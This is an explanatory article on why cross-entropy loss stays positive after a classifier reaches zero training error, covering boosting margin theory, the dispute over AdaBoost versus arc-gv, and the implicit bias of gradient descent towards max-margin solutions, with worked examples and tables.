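# Why cross-entropy loss stays positive after zero training error, and why margins keep growing

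## Why a classifier with no training errors still has a loss

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and ships. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train them on labelled examples by adjusting numerical weights until a number called the loss becomes small. For classification, the loss is usually cross-entropy. A network can label every training example correctly and still have a cross-entropy loss well above zero. If training continues, the loss keeps falling, the weights keep growing, and the network favours the correct class over the others by a widening margin. Engineers commonly train networks long after the last training error has disappeared, and researchers have tried to work out what effect, if any, this has on the classifier.

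### Two scores for the same predictions

For each input, a network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so class k, with logit zₖ, gets probability pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and the training loss is the sum or average of these values over the training set. Training error is the share of training examples whose highest logit belongs to a wrong class.

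Training error depends only on which logit is largest. Cross-entropy depends on how far ahead it is, and a little algebra makes this visible. Write dₖ for the gap between the correct class's logit and the logit of a wrong class k. Dividing the softmax formula through by the exponential of the correct logit turns the loss on the example into

log(1 + Σ e^(−dₖ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026), a study of a training algorithm, uses this form to prove that the loss approaches zero only when every one of these gaps goes to infinity. The smallest gap is the logit margin: the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

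If there are ten classes and the correct logit exceeds each of the other nine by g, the loss is log(1 + 9e^(−g)).

| Lead g | Probability of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |

The prediction is right in all three rows, so the training error is zero in each, but the loss varies by a factor of more than three thousand. The loss never reaches zero, because 9e^(−g) is positive for every finite g (though a computer, with its limited precision, eventually rounds it to zero). Once g is past 5 or so, the loss is very nearly 9e^(−g), and each increase of 1 in g divides it by about 2.7.

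A classifier can predict an example correctly with any loss up to just short of log C, where C is the number of classes and log C is the loss when all the logits tie. That limit is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. A loss below log 2, about 0.69, guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class then has a probability above one half, which no other class can match. If the losses summed over the whole training set come to less than log 2, then each single loss does too, and every prediction is correct. The theorems in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) start from the point where the summed loss is below this threshold, and a footnote adds that perfect training accuracy does not mean a loss of zero. The threshold is strict because it applies to the sum. On 50,000 examples, the average loss has to drop below 0.000014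 to meet it.

Between these limits, a classifier with more training errors can have a lower loss. For example, consider two classifiers on 100 training examples with ten classes. The first gets every example right, with the correct class's logit 1 above each of the others, and its average loss is 1.46. The second gets 99 right with a lead of 10 instead of 1. On the example it gets wrong, one wrong class's logit is 10 above the correct class's, and the other eight are equal to the correct class's. Its average loss is 0.10, about a fifteenth of the first classifier's.

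In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) introduced the term "terminal phase of training" for the period that begins at the epoch (one pass through the training data) when training error first reaches zero and continues while the loss falls towards zero. In practice, they marked its start at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for the large ImageNet collection of photographs, because several standard datasets contain mislabelled images that can keep a network from reaching 100%.

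People also train language models this far. A language model is a classifier that chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that went through their fine-tuning examples 16 times predicted the training tokens almost perfectly, whether there were 200 examples or 3,200. Their accuracy on separate reasoning tests rose with the number of passes. The comparison does not isolate the passes made after the models had memorised the data, so it only suggests that those passes helped, but it does show that near-perfect training accuracy is a poor signal to stop.

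### No finite weights minimise the loss

Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss. It can't use training error this way, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes which logit is largest. The training error is therefore flat nearly everywhere, with jumps between the flat regions.

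The slope of cross-entropy is never zero at finite logits. The loss on one example equals log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) minus the correct class's logit. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to zₖ gives e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), which is pₖ. The remaining term contributes −1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore the list of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, a list with 1 in the correct class's place and 0 everywhere else. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) derives the same result step by step from the derivative of softmax. A step against the gradient raises the correct logit and lowers all the others. In the ten-class case, the slope with respect to the correct logit is −0.77 at a lead of 1, −0.057 at a lead of 5 and −0.0004 at a lead of 10. The slope shrinks along with the loss, which is why progress late in training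 is so slow, but it never reaches zero because softmax cannot output exactly 1 or 0 from finite logits.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced a widely used image classifier, describes the best possible value as "not achievable for finite" logits. It warns that the resulting pressure to keep widening the gap between the correct logit and the others can cause overfitting and make the model too confident to adapt. It proposes label smoothing, which takes a small share of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and a share of 0.1, the target becomes 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, about 4.5, and a wider gap increases it. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*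 (2026) studies regularised losses of this type, which, unlike plain cross-entropy, give each example a single finite set of ideal logits.

Even if the loss has a nonzero gradient with respect to the logits, its gradient with respect to the weights could be zero, because all the examples share one set of weights and the changes that improve different examples might cancel out. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that these changes cannot cancel out for a linear classifier on separable data. A linear classifier's logits are weighted sums of the input's features, and the data are separable if some set of weights, W\*, classifies every training example correctly. From any finite weights W, a small step in the direction of W\* increases every gap between the correct logit and the other logits on every example, because the logits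 are linear in the weights. Every exponential in the loss then shrinks, so the loss falls at a strictly positive rate and the gradient at W cannot be zero.

So there is no point at which gradient descent could come to rest, and the loss has no minimum. Along the sequence W\*, 2W\*, 3W\* and so on, the loss gets arbitrarily close to zero, but it is positive at every finite set of weights. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a small enough step does drive the loss towards zero, and that the length of the weight vector must go to infinity as it does.

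If the same photograph is in the training set twice, once labelled cat and once labelled dog, the two losses add up to log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d), where d is cat's lead over dog. The sum is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 2 log 2, and scaling up the weights increases it whenever d is not 0. Contradictory labels give the loss a finite minimum, but they also make the classes inseparable, so zero training error is impossible.

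Squared loss measures the distance between each output and a fixed target, such as 0 or 1. It has a finite minimum even on separable data, because outputs that keep growing overshoot the target (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*).

### Scale and direction

Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its weights by a number c greater than 1 lowers its loss. The gap between the correct logit and each of the others grows by the factor c, so the loss falls on every example. The order of the logits stays the same, so no prediction changes on the training set or any other input. In the ten-class case, doubling the weights increases a lead of 5 to 10 and cuts the loss by a factor of about 144.

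Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. It reliably lowers the loss only once the training error is zero. For the classifier above, which gets 99 examples right and one badly wrong, doubling the weights doubles the average loss from 0.10 to 0.20, because it also doubles the wrong class's lead on the misclassified example.

In many deep networks, scaling the weights also scales the logits. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its outputs by c to the power L. Fully connected and convolutional networks are homogeneous if they use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and have no bias terms (constants added at each layer). L is then the number of layers, since each layer contributes one factor of c. Bias terms break the rule because a constant added in the last layer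 is multiplied by c only once, while the signal from the first layer is multiplied by c L times. Prieto and colleagues note that even then, the last layer by itself is usually homogeneous, so scaling that layer alone scales the logits.

In a homogeneous network with no training errors, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss at a positive rate. The gradient therefore cannot be zero at any such point, so the argument that the loss has no minimum at finite weights applies to deep networks of this kind as well as to linear classifiers. Training can keep lowering the loss by growing the weights unless something limits their growth, such as weight decay, which pulls them towards zero at every step.

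The raw logit margin is therefore a poor measure of progress. Doubling every weight in a three-layer homogeneous network makes each margin eight times as large without changing which classes the network predicts. The normalised margin removes this effect. It is the smallest logit margin in the training set divided by the weight norm to the power L, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Scaling the weights by a positive factor c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c^L, so the normalised margin stays the same. For a linear classifier, L is 1, and the normalised margin is the smallest margin divided by the norm. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) uses this form to compare weight matrices of different sizes.

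In deep networks, the normalised margin can still change when the outputs do not. Doubling the first layer of a ReLU network and halving the second leaves every output unchanged, but it generally changes the overall norm and therefore the normalised margin. For networks built in layers, Lyu and Li therefore prefer a version that divides by the product of the layers' norms, which this rebalancing does not affect.

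Dividing out the scale of the weights leaves their direction, meaning their proportions to one another. Four training points in the plane show the difference between scale and direction. Let (1, 0) and (0, 1) be positive examples and (−1, 0) and (0, −1) negative ones, and let a linear classifier with weights (a, b) label the point (x, y) by the sign of ax + by. With two classes, the absolute value of ax + by is the predicted class's lead in score over the other class.

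| Weights | Norm | Smallest margin | Normalised margin | Total loss | Score for a new point, (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.72 | −1 |
| (6, 2) | 6.32 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.26 | −2 |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.51 | +2 |
| (4.47, 4.47) | 6.32 | 4.47 | 0.71 | 0.05 | +4.47 |

All four sets of weights have zero training error. Going from (3, 1) to (6, 2) only scales the weights. The margin doubles and the loss drops by nearly two thirds, but the new point stays on the negative side. Going from (3, 1) to (2, 2) changes their direction. The new point's predicted class changes, and the normalised margin, which for this kind of linear classifier is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, more than doubles. No other direction gives a larger normalised margin on these four points, so (2, 2) points in the max-margin direction.

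The loss alone is not enough to tell whether the weights have changed in scale or in direction. The weights (6, 2) have a lower loss than (2, 2), although their boundary is less than half as far from the nearest example. Comparing losses isolates the effect of direction only when the weights have equal norm, as in the second and last rows, where the boundary farther from the nearest example has about a sixth of the loss. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore treats the distinction between scale and direction as essential and uses normalised weights to describe the classifier that training approaches.

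After the last training error disappears, growth in scale alone could make the loss fall and the raw margins widen, even if the classifier's predictions no longer changed for any input. The loss and raw margins therefore leave open whether anything besides scale changes in the terminal phase of training.

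## Boosted decision trees: margins that grew after zero training error

In the 1990s, researchers using an algorithm called AdaBoost first documented that a classifier's error on new examples often kept falling long after its training error had reached zero. Drucker and Cortes noticed the effect, and Quinlan and Breiman later saw it too. The margins in this work are already normalised, so growth in scale alone cannot widen them.

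### How AdaBoost builds a vote

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests on its features. Boosting combines many trees, or other simple classifiers, into one weighted vote. AdaBoost, by Freund and Schapire, does this in rounds. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and equal weights on all training examples at the start, each round has four steps:

1. Train a tree on the weighted examples.
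2. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. This is its weighted error, ε.
3. Give the tree α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) votes.
4. Multiply the weight of each example the tree got wrong by e^α and of each one it got right by e^(−α), then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

A tree with a weighted error of 0.3 gets a voting weight of 0.42. After step 4, the examples it misclassified have exactly half the total weight. The same tree would do no better than random guessing under the new weights, so the next round needs a different tree.

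The four steps are a way of minimising the exponential loss, which is the sum of e^(−m) over the training set, where m is an example's raw margin, the votes for its correct label minus the votes for the wrong one. In *On the Dynamics of Boosting*, Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire describe AdaBoost as coordinate descent on this loss. Each round changes the votes of only one of the trees that the base learner could produce, choosing the tree for which the loss has the steepest slope. If the loss is F, its slope with respect to a tree's votes is −F(1 − 2ε), where ε is the tree's weighted error, so the slope is steepest for the tree with the lowest weighted error. Adding α votes for that tree multiplies the loss by (1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α. Setting the derivative of this factor to zero gives the α of step 3. For a weighted error of 0.3, the loss falls by about 8%.

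With two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is almost equal to the exponential loss e^(−m) when m is large. The two losses differ most on badly misclassified examples, where cross-entropy grows roughly in proportion to the error in the score and the exponential loss grows exponentially. Neither loss reaches zero when the training error does, so AdaBoost can keep adding trees. Each example's weight is proportional to e^(−m), so by then most of the weight is on the examples that the vote classifies correctly by the smallest margins.

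### Five trees and a thousand trees

*Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) applies AdaBoost to a standard letter-recognition dataset, with 16,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. Each example is a randomly distorted image of one of the 26 capital letters in one of 20 fonts, described by 16 numerical features. C4.5, a common tree-learning program, built the decision trees, and a version of AdaBoost for more than two classes combined them.

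A single C4.5 tree got 13.8% of the test examples wrong. With five boosted trees, the training error was already zero and the test error was 8.4% (336 mistakes). With 1,000 trees, the test error fell to 3.1% (124 mistakes). Together, those trees had more than two million nodes, and by the usual reasoning about complexity they should have overfitted badly.

Schapire and colleagues looked at the margins to see what had changed. They scaled the votes to sum to 1 and defined an example's margin as the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong label, so it lies between −1 and 1. Between rounds five and 100, the share of training examples with margins below 0.5 fell from 7.7% to zero, while the training error stayed at zero.

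Boosting raised the small margins partly by lowering the large ones, and the largest margin in the final vote was well below 1. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees equal votes. It gave as many as half of the training examples a margin of exactly 1, but left many more near zero than boosting did. Bagging's test error with 1,000 trees was 6.6%, about twice AdaBoost's, although it also classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly.

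These curves come from single runs and show only a correlation, because adding 995 trees changes many things about a classifier besides its smallest margins. The argument that margins were the cause rested on a theorem.

### A bound without the number of rounds

Freund and Schapire had earlier proved an upper bound on AdaBoost's test error, equal to the training error plus a term of order √(Td/n). Here T is the number of rounds, n is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension of the base classifiers, which measures their complexity as the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. The added term grows with T, so the bound predicts overfitting, but the letter experiment did not show any.

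The 1998 bound replaces T with the margin. For any threshold θ above zero, with high probability over the draw of the training set, the test error is at most

(share of training examples with margin at most θ) + Õ(√(d/(nθ²))),

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The number of trees does not appear. If more rounds push examples above θ without making the individual trees more complex, the bound falls.

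The proof replaces the full vote with a small committee of N trees, drawn at random with probabilities equal to their shares of the vote and then given equal votes. If the full vote has a margin above θ on an example, the committee's margin is below θ/2 with probability at most e^(−Nθ²/8). For θ = 0.5 and a committee of 200, that is about 0.2%, however many trees the full vote has. There are far fewer possible committees of 200 than possible votes of any size, so a standard counting argument limits how much a committee's test error can exceed its training error. A full vote with large margins behaves like one of these committees, but one with tiny margins might need an enormous committee to approximate it.

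Schapire and colleagues give an example in which each base classifier singles out one point and gives every other point the same label. Boosting can combine such classifiers into a vote with no training errors on any dataset, but the vote only memorises the data and is useless on new examples. Its margins are of order 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee.

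They also prove that AdaBoost raises margins if every tree beats chance by a fixed amount. If each tree's weighted error is at most ½ − γ, the share of training examples with margins at most θ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, for any θ below γ. With γ = 0.1 and 16,000 examples, their formula guarantees zero training error after 475 rounds. A version of the result in Høgsgaard (2026), *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, guarantees that every margin is above 0.05 after 968 rounds. So the theory also gives a reason for margins to keep growing well after training error reaches zero. In practice, the trees' weighted errors tend to rise towards ½ as AdaBoost puts more weight on hard examples, which weakens the guarantee.

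The bound is only an upper limit on test error. The actual error may be far below it, so a decrease in the bound does not necessarily mean a decrease in the error. The bound is also very loose. For two classes, 16,000 training examples, a million possible base classifiers and no margin below 0.5, the version for finite sets of classifiers still allows a test error above 25% at 99% confidence. Schapire and colleagues wrote that their bounds only become meaningful with tens of thousands of examples and called for tighter ones.

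Tight bounds took more than 25 years to prove. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) gives the first for finite sets of base classifiers. Høgsgaard proves that AdaBoost's error is at most of order d ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²), plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. This matches an earlier lower bound up to a constant, over a wide range of n, d and γ. The bound is tight in the worst case, meaning that AdaBoost does this badly for some data and some base learner. On other data, such as the letters, it can do much better.

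### Breiman's objection

If large margins explain AdaBoost's success, an algorithm that makes them larger should do better. Breiman (1999) introduced such an algorithm, arc-gv, in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*. It follows AdaBoost's steps but gives each new tree fewer votes once all the margins are positive. It subtracts ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) from AdaBoost's α, where ρ is the smallest margin so far. A tree with a weighted error of 0.3 gets 0.42 votes from AdaBoost, but 0.22 from arc-gv if the smallest margin is 0.2. If the base learner always finds the best tree, arc-gv's minimum margin converges to the largest that any vote can achieve.

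Breiman also proved a bound that depends only on the minimum margin and is sharper than the 1998 bound. *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) points out that the two are easy to compare, because setting θ to the minimum margin removes the first term of the 1998 bound. Arc-gv therefore looked like the better algorithm under both bounds.

Breiman ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 100 rounds, with trees pruned to a fixed number of leaves to hold complexity constant. According to *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2019), arc-gv had better margins on 98% of the training data, so it had not improved a few hard examples at the expense of the rest. Yet its test error was higher than AdaBoost's in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

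Schapire and colleagues already knew of such results in 1998. In one, on ionosphere, a dataset of 351 radar measurements, every margin had increased and so had the test error. They replied that the dataset was much too small for their bounds to apply, and that such experiments showed the theory needed refining but did not contradict it. This reply is logically fair, since a loose upper bound is hard to contradict, but it also means that the bound could not explain which of two algorithms would do better on data of that size.

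### Deeper trees

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated Breiman's experiment with trees of 16 leaves. They needed 500 rounds before arc-gv's margins were clearly higher than AdaBoost's. Arc-gv's test error was again worse on all five datasets. Trees with the same number of leaves can differ in depth, and arc-gv's were deeper. The table gives averages over ten random splits of each dataset, with AdaBoost's figure first and arc-gv's second.

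| Dataset | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

A deep tree makes some of its decisions through a long chain of tests, so it can more easily fit chance patterns in the training set. Allowing deep trees also greatly increases the number of possible 16-leaf trees, so the complexity term in the 1998 bound is larger for arc-gv. Reyzin and Schapire checked this by comparing each individual tree's training and test errors. The gap was larger for arc-gv than for AdaBoost on every dataset; on breast cancer, for example, it was 4.1 percentage points against 3.5. Breiman's comparison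 had therefore changed both the margins and the complexity of the trees.

Depth explains some rows better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the average depths are nearly equal and the gaps between training and test error are 1.9 and 2.0 points, but arc-gv's test error is almost twice AdaBoost's. The argument shows that Breiman's result is compatible with the bound, but not that depth caused the whole difference.

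Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which are trees with a single test, to control complexity properly. Over 100 rounds, arc-gv usually had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had the higher average margin on all five datasets (0.20 to 0.36, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for arc-gv) and the lower test error on four. The 1998 bound depends on the whole distribution of margins, because θ can be set above the smallest few, so arc-gv's larger minimum margin no longer gives it the better bound here. *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) recounts that Grove and Schuurmans had seen the same pattern years earlier with another algorithm that maximises the minimum margin.

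The stump results are weaker evidence than the averages suggest. Several of the differences in test error are tiny, such as 1.10% against 1.12%, and they shrink with more rounds as the two algorithms' margins converge. On three datasets the average minimum margin was negative for both algorithms, so the stumps had not yet reached zero training error. The experiment also did not produce the decisive case, in which arc-gv has higher margins throughout and the base classifiers are equally complex. Reyzin and Schapire left open whether such a case exists.

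The dispute did establish that a larger minimum margin does not by itself mean a lower test error, because the other margins and the complexity of the classifiers that produce them also matter. Even with complexity held fixed, an ensemble's margin distribution can improve without its test error improving.

### Which margin boosting favours

AdaBoost's margin divides the raw margin by the sum of the votes. This sum is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The normalised margin of the earlier four-point example divides by the ordinary norm, also called the L2 norm. The two can favour different classifiers. Take (2, 1) as a positive example and (−2, −1) as a negative one:

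| Weights | Raw margin | Divided by L1 norm | Divided by L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 |

Weights proportional to (1, 0) have the largest L1 margin, and weights proportional to (2, 1) have the largest L2 margin. A new point at (−1, 3) falls in the negative class under (1, 0) and in the positive class under (2, 1).

On these two points, coordinate descent on the exponential loss starting from zero changes only the first weight, because the loss is always twice as steep in that weight as in the second. It therefore moves along (1, 0), while gradient descent changes both weights and moves along (2, 1). Schapire and colleagues suggest that the L1 margin suits features with similar ranges, such as the votes of trees, and that the L2 margin suits inputs with small Euclidean length.

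Driving the loss to zero does not require maximizing either margin, since scaling up any vote with no training errors is enough. Rudin and colleagues note that AdaBoost's large margins must therefore come from how it descends the loss. AdaBoost is guaranteed at least half the maximum L1 margin, but it does not always reach the maximum. Rudin and colleagues constructed a case with four examples and five base classifiers in which its margin can settle at 1/3 when 1/2 is possible. This happens if the base learner returns classifiers that are good enough but not the best available. Coordinate descent with small enough steps does converge to the maximum L1 margin, according to earlier proofs that Soudry and colleagues cite as the closest precedent for their own work on gradient descent.

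## Sixteen points in the plane: what gradient descent does to a linear classifier

Gradient descent turns a linear classifier towards the direction with the largest L2 margin, as Soudry and colleagues proved. Coordinate descent with small steps leads instead to the largest L1 margin. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias because it comes from the training algorithm, not the loss. So the direction of a linear classifier's weights keeps changing after the last training error has gone, but extremely slowly.

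### A data set with a known answer

Soudry and colleagues illustrated their theorem with sixteen points in the plane. Two positive examples lie at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and two negative examples lie at the opposite points, (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). Among lines through the origin, the one perpendicular to (1, 1) is farthest from these four points, at a distance of √2, about 1.41, from each. The other twelve points, six from each class, lie at random positions farther from that line, and removing them would not move it. The four nearest points are the support vectors, the examples that determine the max-margin solution.

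Starting from zero weights, gradient descent behaved on these points as the theorem predicts. The norm of the weights grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, the loss fell in proportion to one over the number of steps, and the angle between the weights and (1, 1) shrank much more slowly than the loss. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, did not change where the weights were heading. (Adam, a more elaborate training method, ended up in a different direction on a stretched copy of the data.)

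With only the four support vectors, gradient descent starting at zero would have moved along (1, 1) from the first step, because those points are symmetric about that direction. The other twelve points turn the weights away from (1, 1) early in training, when all the examples still have similar gradients.

### The theorem

Without an intercept, a negative example at x has the same effect on the loss as a positive example at −x. One can therefore flip the sign of every negative example and treat them all as positive. An example's margin is then w·x, the weighted sum of its features. The theorem describes the weights after t steps as

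w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. It points in the max-margin direction because a vector whose smallest margin is 1 has a normalised margin of one over its norm, which is largest for the shortest vector. For the sixteen points, ŵ is (0.5, 0.5). The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets, so it becomes negligible beside the first term as log t grows, and the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ.

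The result holds for any starting weights, provided the steps are small enough for the loss to fall steadily. The limit on step size depends on the curvature of the loss and the size of the inputs. "Almost all" means that data drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy the condition with probability one. The exceptions are data sets in which some support vector lies at the minimum distance but contributes nothing to ŵ. The 2018 journal version covers these too. In these cases, the remainder grows at most as fast as log log t, so the direction still converges to that of ŵ.

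An intercept changes the result slightly. If it is the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, it counts towards the norm, so gradient descent finds the max-margin solution in the enlarged space. This can differ from the solution of a standard support vector machine, which leaves the intercept out of the norm.

### Why only the closest examples matter in the end

The argument is easiest to follow with the exponential loss, here the sum of e^(−w·x) over the examples, which cross-entropy matches at large margins.

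1. The gradient is nowhere zero at finite weights, so the weights grow without limit and every margin goes to infinity.
2. Suppose that the direction settles down, so that w is roughly g times a fixed vector u, with g growing. Each example pulls the weights towards itself with a strength of e^(−g u·x). If u·x is 1 for one example and 2 for another, the pull of the more distant one is weaker by a factor of e^g, which is about 22,000 when g is 10. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins have any noticeable effect.
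3. From then on, each step adds positive multiples of those examples to the weights. The sum of these additions grows without limit, so the starting weights and the early pulls of the other examples become negligible. The limiting direction is therefore a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients.
4. Rescale that direction so that the smallest margin is 1. The result is a vector ŵ = Σ αₙxₙ in which no coefficient αₙ is negative and αₙ is zero for every example with a margin above 1.

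These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the support vector machine, which computes the max-margin boundary directly. KKT conditions are necessary for an optimum in many constrained problems, and here they are also sufficient. If another vector v gives every example a margin of at least 1, then v·ŵ = Σ αₙ v·xₙ, which is at least Σ αₙ. That sum equals the squared length of ŵ, because ŵ·xₙ is 1 wherever αₙ is positive. Since v·ŵ cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, v is at least as long as ŵ.

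The logarithm comes from the same exponential. If w is g times ŵ, each support vector contributes a term proportional to e^(−g) to the gradient. So g grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g), which means it grows like log t.

Step 2 assumes that the direction converges, which a rigorous proof has to establish. Soudry and colleagues write the weights as ŵ log t plus a remainder, substitute this into the update rule, and track the remainder. Between steps t and t + 1, the term ŵ log t grows by about ŵ/t, which cancels the largest part of the gradient. On almost all data sets, the length of the remainder then grows by at most a constant times 1/t^ν per step, for some ν above 1. The sum of these bounds over all steps is finite, so the remainder stays bounded.

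### Two points by hand

For two points at right angles, the whole course of training has a simple formula. Let the examples, with signs already flipped, be (1, 0) and (0, 2). Use the exponential loss, start from zero weights, and make the steps infinitely small, so that t is continuous time (this limit is gradient flow). The loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), and each weight follows its own equation:

dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁), so w₁ = log(1 + t)

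dw₂/dt = 2e^(−2w₂), so w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t)

The shortest vector with both margins at least 1 is ŵ = (1, 0.5). Its length is 1.118, so the largest possible normalised margin is 0.894.

| Time t | Weights | Loss | Norm | Smallest margin | Normalised margin | Angle to ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.40, 1.86) | 0.115 | 3.03 | 2.40 | 0.791 | 11.2° |
| 1,000 | (6.91, 4.15) | 0.00125 | 8.06 | 6.91 | 0.857 | 4.4° |
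| 1,000,000 | (13.82, 7.60) | 0.00000125 | 15.77 | 13.82 | 0.876 | 2.3° |

The training error is zero from the first instant. At that moment the weights point along (1, 2), the sum of the two examples, and the normalised margin is only 0.447. The longer example contributes more to the gradient at first, but its margin also grows faster, which shrinks its contribution.

Between t = 10 and t = 1,000,000 the smallest raw margin grows by a factor of 5.76. Most of this growth comes from the norm, which grows by a factor of 5.20, while the change of direction contributes a factor of only 1.11. It still alters the predicted class of some inputs, though. A new point at (−4, 7) has a score of +1.4 at t = 1,000, when the loss is already close to zero, and −2.1 at t = 1,000,000.

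As t grows, the remainder w(t) − ŵ log t approaches ρ = (0, log 2). Soudry and colleagues give a general rule for this limit when the support vectors span the data. For each support vector x, the step size times e^(−x·ρ) must equal that vector's coefficient α. The coefficients in this example are 1 and ¼, and (0, log 2) satisfies the rule with a step size of 1, which is the value to use when t measures time.

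In this example, the weights' perpendicular distance from the max-margin line is 0.59 at t = 10 and 0.62 at t = 1,000,000. They never move closer to the line but travel almost parallel to it, so their angle to ŵ shrinks only because they get farther from the origin.

### A loss that falls fast and a margin that rises slowly

In general, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, the norm grows in proportion to log t, and the gap between the normalised margin and its maximum shrinks at least as fast as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues show with a simple construction that this last rate cannot be improved in general. In the two-point example the gap is about 0.25/log t, so halving it requires squaring the training time. The last two rows of the table show this, with the loss falling by a factor of a thousand while the gap shrinks from 0.037 to 0.018. The gap reaches 0.01 when t is about 80 billion,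 and 0.001 when t is about 10^108.

No one can train long enough to reach that limit, but good performance on new data doesn't require it. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) cites a result by Shamir showing that gradient descent gives enough of the training examples a large enough margin to guarantee such performance long before the smallest margin approaches its maximum. Similarly, in boosting, the whole distribution of margins mattered more than the smallest one.

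### Several classes and several layers

For more than two classes, Soudry and colleagues prove the same formula for each class's weight vector, with a bounded remainder for almost all separable data sets and small enough steps. The limiting vectors have the smallest sum of squared lengths among those that put the correct class's logit at least 1 above every other logit on every example. The two-class argument still applies because, once the correct logit's leads d over the wrong ones are large, the loss on an example is close to the sum of e^(−d) over the wrong classes. Each pair of an example and a wrong class then acts like one example in the two-class problem, and the pairs with the smallest leads serve as support vectors.

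The result also depends on how the weights enter the classifier, even between models that can represent exactly the same linear classifiers. Multiplying several weight matrices with no activation function between them still gives a linear classifier. If the matrices are unrestricted, gradient flow that drives the loss to zero again leads to the largest L2 margin. If all but the last are diagonal, Vardi reports, gradient flow favours a margin that divides by a different measure of length, which depends on the number of layers. With two layers, this is the L1 norm, which AdaBoost's margin also uses.

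### Why the tail of the loss matters

The argument relies on the loss falling exponentially at large margins. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed that other losses also lead to the max-margin solution if their slope shrinks faster than every power of the margin. This result requires some technical conditions and assumes that the weights and gradients converge in direction. If the slope shrinks only as a power of the margin, gradient descent does not converge to the max-margin solution.

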